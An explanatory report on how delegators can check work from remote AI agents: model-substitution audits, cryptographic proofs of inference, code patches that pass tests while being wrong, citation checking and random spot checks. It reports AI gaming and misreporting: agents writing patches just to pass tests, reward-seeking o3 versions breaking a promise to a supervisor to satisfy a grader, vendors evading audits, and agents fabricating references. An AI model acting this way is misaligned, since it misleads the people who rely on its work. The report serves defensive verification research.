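A model from another family is easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model is much harder. The last two rows list nominally the same substitute, so how a company serves a model may matter a great deal. Doubling the number of requests did not improve detection in the last row.

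Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests for the same range of honest settings, and neither caught any of the 10% substitutions. One of the tests came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which also explains that a vendor can cheat by recognizing test questions and sending them to the real model. Using randomly chosen ordinary requests as tests makes that harder. Another recent audit, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged 78% of substitutions but also 8% of honest changes in temperature.

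These tests are much less useful for judging a remote agent. API-TAIL needs the exact prompt and the advertised model's weights, and many vendors use closed models whose weights outsiders can't get. Even with an open model, a delegator that receives a sales report doesn't know what instructions, database results and earlier drafts the model read before writing it. Hidden instructions alone can mislead the test, which raised an alarm in 79% to 99% of audits of one endpoint that openly adds its own instructions. The test also requires that the delegator was promised a particular model.

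### A proof that a named model gave the output

A vendor with a closed model can instead prove cryptographically which model it ran. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this. A proof of inference generally works as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights. In FlashProve the commitment doesn't reveal them.
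2. The vendor runs the model on the delegator's input and returns the output.
3. A separate program, the prover, works through the computation and produces a proof that the committed weights give this output for this input.
4. The delegator checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. It needs neither the weights nor a specialized chip.

As in Freivalds' test, random challenges make it extremely unlikely that a false claim will pass. The delegator has to trust the cryptography and its own checking software. With a closed model, it also has to trust that the developer's published commitment is for the advertised model, because the proof shows only that the vendor used the committed weights. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute a commitment of the kind used in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

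The costs below come from Solberg and from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) |
| Proving time, compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
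| Time to check on a CPU | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Covers by default | one token | the whole reply |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

By default, FlashProve proves only one token (a word or piece of a word), so a valid proof leaves the rest of a long answer unproved. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard.

Progress has been fast. The only earlier proof for the same Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and costs about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for an agent whose model handled a million tokens in pieces of that size would cost about $16 and take a little over six hours on one chip. This could be reasonable for an important report, but not for most routine jobs.

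Both systems also change the model slightly. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the results can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so the vendor has to serve a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time on a standard set of texts. For two newer Qwen models, the change lowered scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points.

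Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the model as it is and allows for rounding, but checks only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a vendor could skip almost half of the work, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

### A fully attested report that is wrong

Suppose the vendor supplies every kind of evidence for the sales report. It publishes its agent program, runs it in an enclave, attaches a proof to each model call, and signs the final file. The delegator checks all of this and finds no fault. The report's total is still too low, because the agent never opened the separate table where the company keeps its northern region's sales.

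All of the evidence is accurate. The published program ran, the named model made every decision, including the one to read only the main table, and the vendor released this exact file. A more thorough proof would only confirm that the model made the mistake. The evidence would be just as valid if the agent had opened the right table and the database had returned last year's figures. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' answers from what FlashProve-Next proves.

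Evidence of origin can still make a correct result more likely if the delegator knows how well the named model usually performs. In the medical exam example, 84% of the answers were right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. If a delegator applies the check described earlier, which passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 94% of the answers it accepts from the official service will be right, compared with 65% from a reseller. With proof that it is getting the real model, the delegator can rely on the 94% figure. But that figure is an average over many answers, so it doesn't show whether this report includes the northern region.

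The vendor could also test the artifact inside the enclave and attest that it passed. This would be evidence of correctness, but only as good as the test. The automated fact-checker that Jin and colleagues tried as a second guardrail missed 19% of the false responses and wrongly flagged 39% of the true ones. Simply comparing the regions in the report with those in the company's records would have caught the missing region, and a delegator with access to the records could do that without any attestation.

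## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

A delegator usually checks a code patch that has no formal proof by running tests. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. A delegator that relies on tests alone accepts every plausible patch, including the wrong ones.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened. A real delegator will often have weaker tests than the benchmark's, because nobody has yet fixed the problem and written tests for the fix.

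### Silencing an error without fixing its cause

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a plausible but wrong patch to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The `Point2D` function makes a point from two coordinates and should reject imaginary ones, such as the square root of −1. A user reported that `Point2D(1, 2)` crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates when SymPy's automatic evaluation was off.

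The function raises an error if Python treats the imaginary part of any coordinate as true. With evaluation on, SymPy evaluates the imaginary part of 1 to 0, which Python treats as false. If evaluation is off, SymPy leaves it as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever its value, so the function raises an error even for a real coordinate like 1.

The developers changed the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The agent CodeStory made the program skip the check whenever evaluation was off. Both changes make `Point2D(1, 2)` work and pass the benchmark's tests. But with the agent's patch, `Point2D` also accepts the square root of −1 as a coordinate when evaluation is off. A delegator that tried only the example from the bug report would conclude that the agent had fixed the bug.

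### How many plausible patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix, so the researchers first ran all of each project's tests. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%.

They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to search for inputs on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It finds functions that lead to the changed code and has a language model write tests that one version should pass and the other fail. It runs each promising test 20 times on both versions to discard unreliable ones. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The projects' own tests had missed the difference in 215 of these.

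A patch can behave differently without being wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Eleven of the 22 had broken something that used to work, as in the SymPy case, and another six fixed the bug for only some inputs. From the clear errors, the researchers estimate that 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

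The rejection rate in a larger study falls between these figures. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a program had to send a password to another program as text. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of value. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

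### What maintainers would accept

Software maintainers expect a patch to do more than pass the tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written ones.

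METR divided each model's merge rate by this 68% baseline. If the maintainers would have merged 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The models' merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their automated test scores with this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

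This gap does not measure how often the code was wrong, because the maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

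In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) test later models on a harder benchmark of the same kind. They cite METR's findings as a reason for building it around maintainers' own standards. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote the criteria for 150 tasks, and a patch scores zero if it has any fault that would stop them from merging it. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports about 30% on the hardest tasks for Claude Fable 5, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model.

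These scores include partial credit for quality, and the tasks are deliberately hard, so subtracting them from METR's figures would not show a trend. They do suggest that METR's gap no longer describes current agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark's newer version also gives zero to runs that used sources containing the solution. A delegator that sees only the patch could not apply this rule.

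### When the tests are at fault

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had recommended it to other developers but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers checked each flagged task, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

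Some tests were too strict and rejected correct patches that lacked details of the developers' solution never mentioned in the task description. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The true share could be higher, because when a test wrongly passes a patch, there is no failure to investigate.

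The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task by writing an incomplete fix that weak tests don't catch, by guessing an unstated detail, or by having seen the real solution in training. Passing in any of these ways isn't good evidence that the model would do well on a delegator's job.

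A delegator that writes its own tests can make the same mistakes, probably more often, since it has no finished solution to run the tests on. Overly strict tests reject correct work, and an honest vendor then has to redo it or guess what the delegator had in mind.

### Why optimizing against tests widens the gap

In the earlier example of a vendor that gets 800 of 1,000 jobs right, 60 wrong results passed the check, and about 93% of the accepted work was right. Now suppose the agent can run the tests itself and try up to five times. If it can't do the other 200 jobs, but each wrong attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing, about 166 wrong patches will pass, along with nearly all 800 right ones. The share of accepted patches that are right falls to 83% because the agent has had more chances to find gaps in the same tests.

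Real attempts aren't independent, but experiments show an effect in the same direction. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review one that used 449 tasks and two older models. A separate tool wrote tests from the problem descriptions, and the models revised their patches using the results. The researchers then ran hidden tests:

| Model and stage | Passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
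|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first version | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first version | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision increased the number of passing patches by 22 for each model. But the number of these that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so more than half of the apparent gain came from incorrect patches. Revision still produced eight or nine more good patches per model, so a delegator shouldn't necessarily forbid it.

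Training can have a similar effect on the model itself, as with the reward hacking mentioned earlier. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when its output passes a grader, which is often a set of tests. A model that has learned to pass the grader is hard to tell from one that has learned to do the job, because both behave the same whenever the grader rewards good work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

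The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, even on trivial coding style.

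In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The results don't show how often agents on the market write code just to satisfy a test, because the o3 versions were not the released product and the researchers set up the conflicts on purpose. But a delegator's acceptance tests also grade an agent's code. If the delegator hands them over with the job, a model with this tendency can write code just to pass them.

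### Tests that the agent writes itself

Remote agents often deliver tests with their patches. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied successful patches from 18 recent models and found that 81.5% of those for SWE-bench Verified added or changed tests. To see how useful the tests were, the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 of the roughly 450 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

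This is a good result, but all of these patches had already passed the benchmark's tests. An agent that misunderstands the job is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests. If CodeStory had written a test for its SymPy patch, the test might well have checked that `Point2D(1, 2)` no longer crashed, and it would have passed.

Some tests don't detect the original bug. A test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new. Goel and colleagues report that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few of the tests had a recorded run showing them going from failing to passing. The delegator can check this by running the agent's tests on the old code. FrontierCode does this automatically and requires the tests to fail. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that code owners, who have to approve AI-written fixes, strongly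 prefer a fix that comes with such a test.

A test can meet this standard and still be too weak. The imagined SymPy test would fail on the old code and pass on the wrong patch. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 619 tasks that runs generated tests on large pools of candidate patches. The best system's tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. They also passed on every sampled patch labeled correct and failed on every one labeled incorrect for only 9% of tasks.

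Claims about speed are especially easy to leave untested, because a test that checks only a program's output will pass on the slow version too. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 fixes that agents wrote to make software faster, and only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. In one of the fixes that included one, Devin reported cutting a calculation in a scheduling program from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers merged the patch in just over an hour, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

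The researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

A delegator can measure coverage, meaning which lines of a patch the tests run. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Dipongkor and colleagues (2026) of 4,882 patches from agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the new lines in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. When agents changed both code and tests, their tests increased coverage in only 35.9% of the Java patches and 22.5% of the Python ones. Low coverage is a clear warning, but a test can run a line without checking its result, so high coverage is only weak evidence that a patch is correct.

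### What helps, and what it costs

The delegator can keep some of its tests secret. In the experiment with the two older models, between a fifth and a third of the patches that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones. The main drawback of hidden tests is the work of writing them. They also become less useful over time, because if the delegator explains which hidden test failed, the agent can write its next patch to pass that test. Saying only that the patch failed keeps the test secret but makes an honest repair harder.

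The delegator should also run the tests on its own machine, in a setup that the patch can't change. Wu and colleagues mention an early study of automatic repair in which the tests for the PHP programming language ran partly on the interpreter that the patch had modified.

Differential testing, the method behind PatchDiff, runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. PatchDiff used the developers' fix as its standard, but a delegator that already had a correct fix wouldn't need the agent. The delegator can compare the patch with its old code, since most behavior should stay the same. In the SymPy case, this would show that the new version accepts an imaginary coordinate, which the old one refused, and that `Point2D(1, 2)` now works. Somebody would then have to decide which of these changes the job called for.

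Another approach is to undo a patch piece by piece and see which pieces are needed for the tests to pass. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found that an average of 11% of the pieces in an agent's patch were unneeded by this measure, slightly less than in developers' own patches. But 89% of the agents' unneeded pieces that the researchers examined changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error. A delegator who sees only that the tests pass would not learn of these changes.

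Removing such pieces automatically is risky. When Goel and colleagues tried it using only the tests available to the agent, they removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what they removed was needed. About 11% of the trimmed patches no longer passed the benchmark's tests. The method seems more useful for showing a reviewer where to look.

In property-based testing, the delegator writes a general rule and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. For SymPy, the rule could be that `Point2D` rejects every coordinate with a nonzero imaginary part, whether evaluation is on or off. The tool would probably expose the bad patch within a few tries. A thousand random inputs will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 1% of inputs, but have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that affects one in a million. A backdoor that responds to a single secret value would almost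 certainly go undetected. Goel and colleagues suggest property-based testing as a next step but did not measure how much it helps.

Mutation testing checks the tests rather than the patch. A tool plants small bugs, called mutants, in working code and counts how many the tests catch. The share they miss gives the delegator an estimate of how often wrong patches pass. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the benchmark's tests missed about 23% of the mutants. The rate for an agent's mistakes is probably higher, because an agent that revises its patch until the tests pass has already removed the mistakes the tests can catch.

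Mutants can also help researchers write better tests. Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, which exposed at least one wrongly accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that no other test had run raised the number only to 198. The researchers then had a model invent wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote new tests to catch them, which raised the number to 251. The process cost about $5 for each task it improved.

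The stronger tests could also reject correct code. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, so the researchers had to inspect every task by hand and correct those tests. The method also starts from a known correct patch, which a delegator with a new problem doesn't have.

Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to test, but reviewers disagree. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Careful review also takes a lot of time. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks and grading criteria spent more than 40 hours on each task.

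In everyday use, review is often much lighter. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 agent-written patches that open-source projects had merged, and in 79% found no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. Many of those patches may have been fine, but the merge alone doesn't show that anyone checked them closely. A delegator with little time for review can use that time better by running the automatic comparisons first. Deciding a specific question, such as whether a point may have an imaginary coordinate, takes far less work than reading the whole patch for errors.

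## Checking reports against sources the agent did not supply

A delegator can test a patch by running it, but not a market analysis. Research reports, literature reviews, summaries and data sets consist of claims about the world, so the delegator has to check them against something outside the artifact. The agent's own references are a good place to start, but a delegator that reads nothing else sees only the evidence the agent selected.

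### One claim at a time

Suppose a remote agent delivers a report on the Polish market for bicycle locks. One sentence reads "Sales grew 12% in 2025 because thefts rose" and links to a trade association's page. The delegator can check it in four steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims. This one contains two, that sales grew by 12% and that thefts caused the growth. Each claim has to keep its place, date and units.
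2. Check that the source exists by opening the link or, for a paper, looking up its title and authors in a database.
3. Read the source to see whether it supports the claim. The page may give 12% for all of Europe, or not mention thefts.
4. Look for an independent source, such as the national statistics office.

The third and fourth steps need separate verdicts. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has its checking model judge the citation using only the cited source and judge the fact using all the evidence. A true claim with the wrong reference therefore fails the first test and passes the second. The benchmark also instructs the model not to count a failure to obtain a source as a contradiction.

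To check a longer report, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One table marks the sources each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it. Comparing them reveals statements that no listed source supports and statements supported by a source other than the one cited.

The same steps work for other artifacts with small changes. Each row of a data set contains claims that the delegator can check against the original records. With a summary, the delegator usually has the source already and can start at the third step. A long report can contain hundreds of claims, so a delegator may have to check a random sample.

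### When a second source is independent

A second source is independent of the first if whatever might make the first wrong would not also cause the same error in the second. Independence can fail in three ways.

The agent may have written the source. For example, the vendor might run a market news site and use the same agent to write its articles, including one that gives the 12% figure. The article would then agree with the report because the agent wrote both.

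Both sources may also have taken the figure from the same place. If two newspapers got the 12% from a lock maker's press release, they count as one piece of evidence, and ten newspapers repeating it would too. The delegator has to trace the figure back to whoever measured it.

Finally, the agent may have chosen which sources to show the delegator. Suppose twelve separate surveys of the market exist, and the agent sends only the five that found growth. All five are genuine and none copies another, but together they are misleading. The delegator can discover this only by searching for sources itself.

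Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a similar test for auditors of AI agents. They grade an auditor on who controls it, which components it shares with the agent, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades determines the result. Their rule that "unknown is not independent" is sensible for sources too. If the delegator can't find out where a figure came from, it shouldn't count the figure as confirmation.

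### References to things that do not exist

Early chatbots often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The rate is much lower for systems that search the web. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested links from ten systems, mostly from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed.

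Rao and colleagues looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate invented links from dead ones. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, which would include links to real pages the archive never saved. Research agents that write long reports invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that run a simple search. But the first figure combines 13.3% for Google's agent with 3.5% for OpenAI's, so the difference between vendors was larger than the difference between types of system.

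References to academic papers have improved similarly, though many from earlier systems contained smaller errors. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) checked 641 references from three systems available in mid-2025. It found that 3% were invented and 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the first author or the title. In July 2026, a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5, got all 40 of its references right on the one project they tried.

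Web search probably accounts for much of this progress. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and the five released in 2026 still fabricated 35.3% of their references. A delegator doesn't know whether a remote agent searched the web, and should therefore look up the references even if the vendor uses a recent model.

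Invented references have also reached professional work. Rao and colleagues cite *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Looking up the cases would have exposed the problem, but expert readers often don't check references this way. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the company GPTZero found 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

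Software can look up references, but it raises many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had other serious problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. If a report has 100 references and three are invented, a tool like RefChecker would probably flag those three and about 50 good ones, and someone would have to look up all of them.

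The delegator should find the cited work itself, because a reference that appears in another paper may still be fabricated. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in one of every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

Vendors can fix most broken links before delivery. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%, though the tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%. A working link is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

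### Real references that do not support the claim

The best evidence on this comes from *Cited but Not Verified*, in which Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, fetched each cited page, and used another model to judge it against the claim it was cited for. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

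These figures are probably somewhat harsh. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the method applied each reference to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a different method and found that 50% to 79% of the citations from five research agents were accurate, a similar range.

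Longer searches made the problem worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every depth, more than 90% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. A delegator that clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would notice no difference between the first row and the last.

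A failed citation does not mean the claim is false. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents that pass notes to one another. In one of these systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced about 85% of the errors. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements its notes didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the source of a statement that the notes did support. Hirsch and colleagues needed each agent's inputs to tell these errors apart. A delegator doesn't have those inputs, so it can only look for another source before deciding that a claim is wrong.

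### How accurate automatic checkers are

Checking hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so a delegator may want to use another AI system. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems on 621 claims from research reports, some with planted errors. These systems search beyond the report's own references, so they can also check claims that have no reference.

| Type of checker | Correct verdicts |
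|---|---|
| Reads short excerpts from search results | 52% to 59% |
| General research agent used as a checker | 68% to 69% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have done as well as the checkers in the first row. DeepFact-Eval does better because it reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details. It costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces this to 21 cents per claim but lowers accuracy to 76%.

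The published scores imply that the GPT-5 version passes about 92% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. In a report with 200 claims, 20 of them unsupported, the checker would flag about 31 claims, roughly half of them wrongly, and pass four unsupported ones. This saves the delegator a lot of reading but doesn't make the report safe to accept without further thought.

Human experts checking reports in their own fields without help were right about only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims. After they reviewed verdicts and evidence from successively better AI checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. A wrong AI verdict led them to abandon a correct answer in only 2.8% of cases. Human reviewers therefore seem more useful for judging a checker's evidence than for checking claims from scratch.

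A checker with the right evidence can still misjudge a claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models by giving them the relevant evidence mixed with unrelated passages. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of 300 claims correctly. One three times as large judged 156 correctly, mainly because it declined to decide more often. Without the relevant evidence, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps from memory. A delegator can require the checker to quote the passage it relied on, but the checker may misread a passage it quotes accurately. A checker built on the same model as the remote agent may also make the same mistakes.

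### What the claims do not reveal

A report can pass every step and still leave out the most important fact, because checking claims only tests what the report contains. If the lock report never mentions a new law that requires landlords to provide bicycle storage, checking its claims won't reveal the omission. *DRBench Pro* (2026) therefore treats accuracy and coverage as separate questions.

To measure omissions, the delegator needs its own list of what the report should include. It could find 20 relevant items through a separate search and count how many appear in the report. If 15 do, the agent has probably found about three-quarters of the relevant material, or less if the delegator's items were easier to find than the rest. For a data set, the delegator can compare the number of rows with the total in an official register.

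Hell and colleagues made this comparison with papers that experts had chosen for eight physics projects. ChatGPT Deep Research invented no references but missed 176 of the experts' 194 papers. That count overstates the problem, because it includes papers that the system found but put in a different category, such as "review" instead of "recent". The experts' lists were also incomplete, omitting 119 of the system's entries that the experts later judged relevant.

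A slanted selection of sources is harder to detect because each source can be sound. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked research agents leading questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. Depending on the system, 55% to 95% of the answers gave only one side. GPT-5 gave one-sided answers even when the researchers asked about the same debate from opposite directions. A delegator can test for this by requesting the report twice with opposite wording. If each report supports the side its request favored, neither is a fair survey.

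The slant can also come from the search. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave a public research agent the same documents in two orders, one with supporting evidence first and the other with opposing evidence first. They scored each document from −1 (against) to +1 (for). After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the orders. Longer searches may reduce the gap, but an agent can stop early. Xiao and colleagues developed a correction that brings the estimate closer to the average of all the documents. It requires a record of how likely the agent was to choose each document, which a delegator would have to get from the vendor.

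Finally, a report can draw a faulty conclusion from true statements. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a report that recommended combining three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run. Each had worked when tested on its own. The report concluded that together they would keep a very large model fast, but none of its sources had tested the combination.

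One study compared the main conclusions of reports from seven systems with all the documents each report cited. In every test, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence supported. The share was about a quarter for GPT Sol 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. An AI model did the scoring, and a human reader agreed with only 62% of its objections, so the true rates may be lower.

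One likely cause is that the agents rarely read their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, with both relying mostly on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the two models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. A delegator that already has the key documents can send them with the job and give the same instruction.

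The scoring method needs only the report and its sources, so a delegator can use it without seeing how the remote agent worked. For each conclusion, one AI agent collects supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looks for passages that limit or contradict the conclusion. This can show that a conclusion is too strong, but the search doesn't include documents the remote agent never cited.

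## Random spot checks and what they guarantee

A delegator that can't check every claim in a report or every row in a data set can spot-check the work by closely examining a randomly chosen part of it. Because the choice is random, the delegator can calculate its chance of catching a given amount of bad work, even from a hostile agent.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose a share *f* of the delivered items is wrong, and a close check recognizes a wrong item with probability *d*. One random check lands on a wrong item with probability *f* and then recognizes it with probability *d*, so it exposes an error with probability *fd*. If the delegator makes *n* independent checks, then

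chance of finding nothing = (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table gives the chance of finding at least one error. All columns except the last assume that a check never misses a wrong item.

| Share wrong | 20 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | Checks needed for 95% | Checks needed for 95% if each misses half of wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% | 59 | 119 |
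| 10% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | 29 | 59 |

The size of the delivery doesn't appear in the formula. If 5% of the rows in a data set are wrong, 59 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding one, whether the data set has 2,000 rows or 2 million. In a small delivery, a sample that never picks the same item twice has a slightly higher chance of finding an error than the formula gives.

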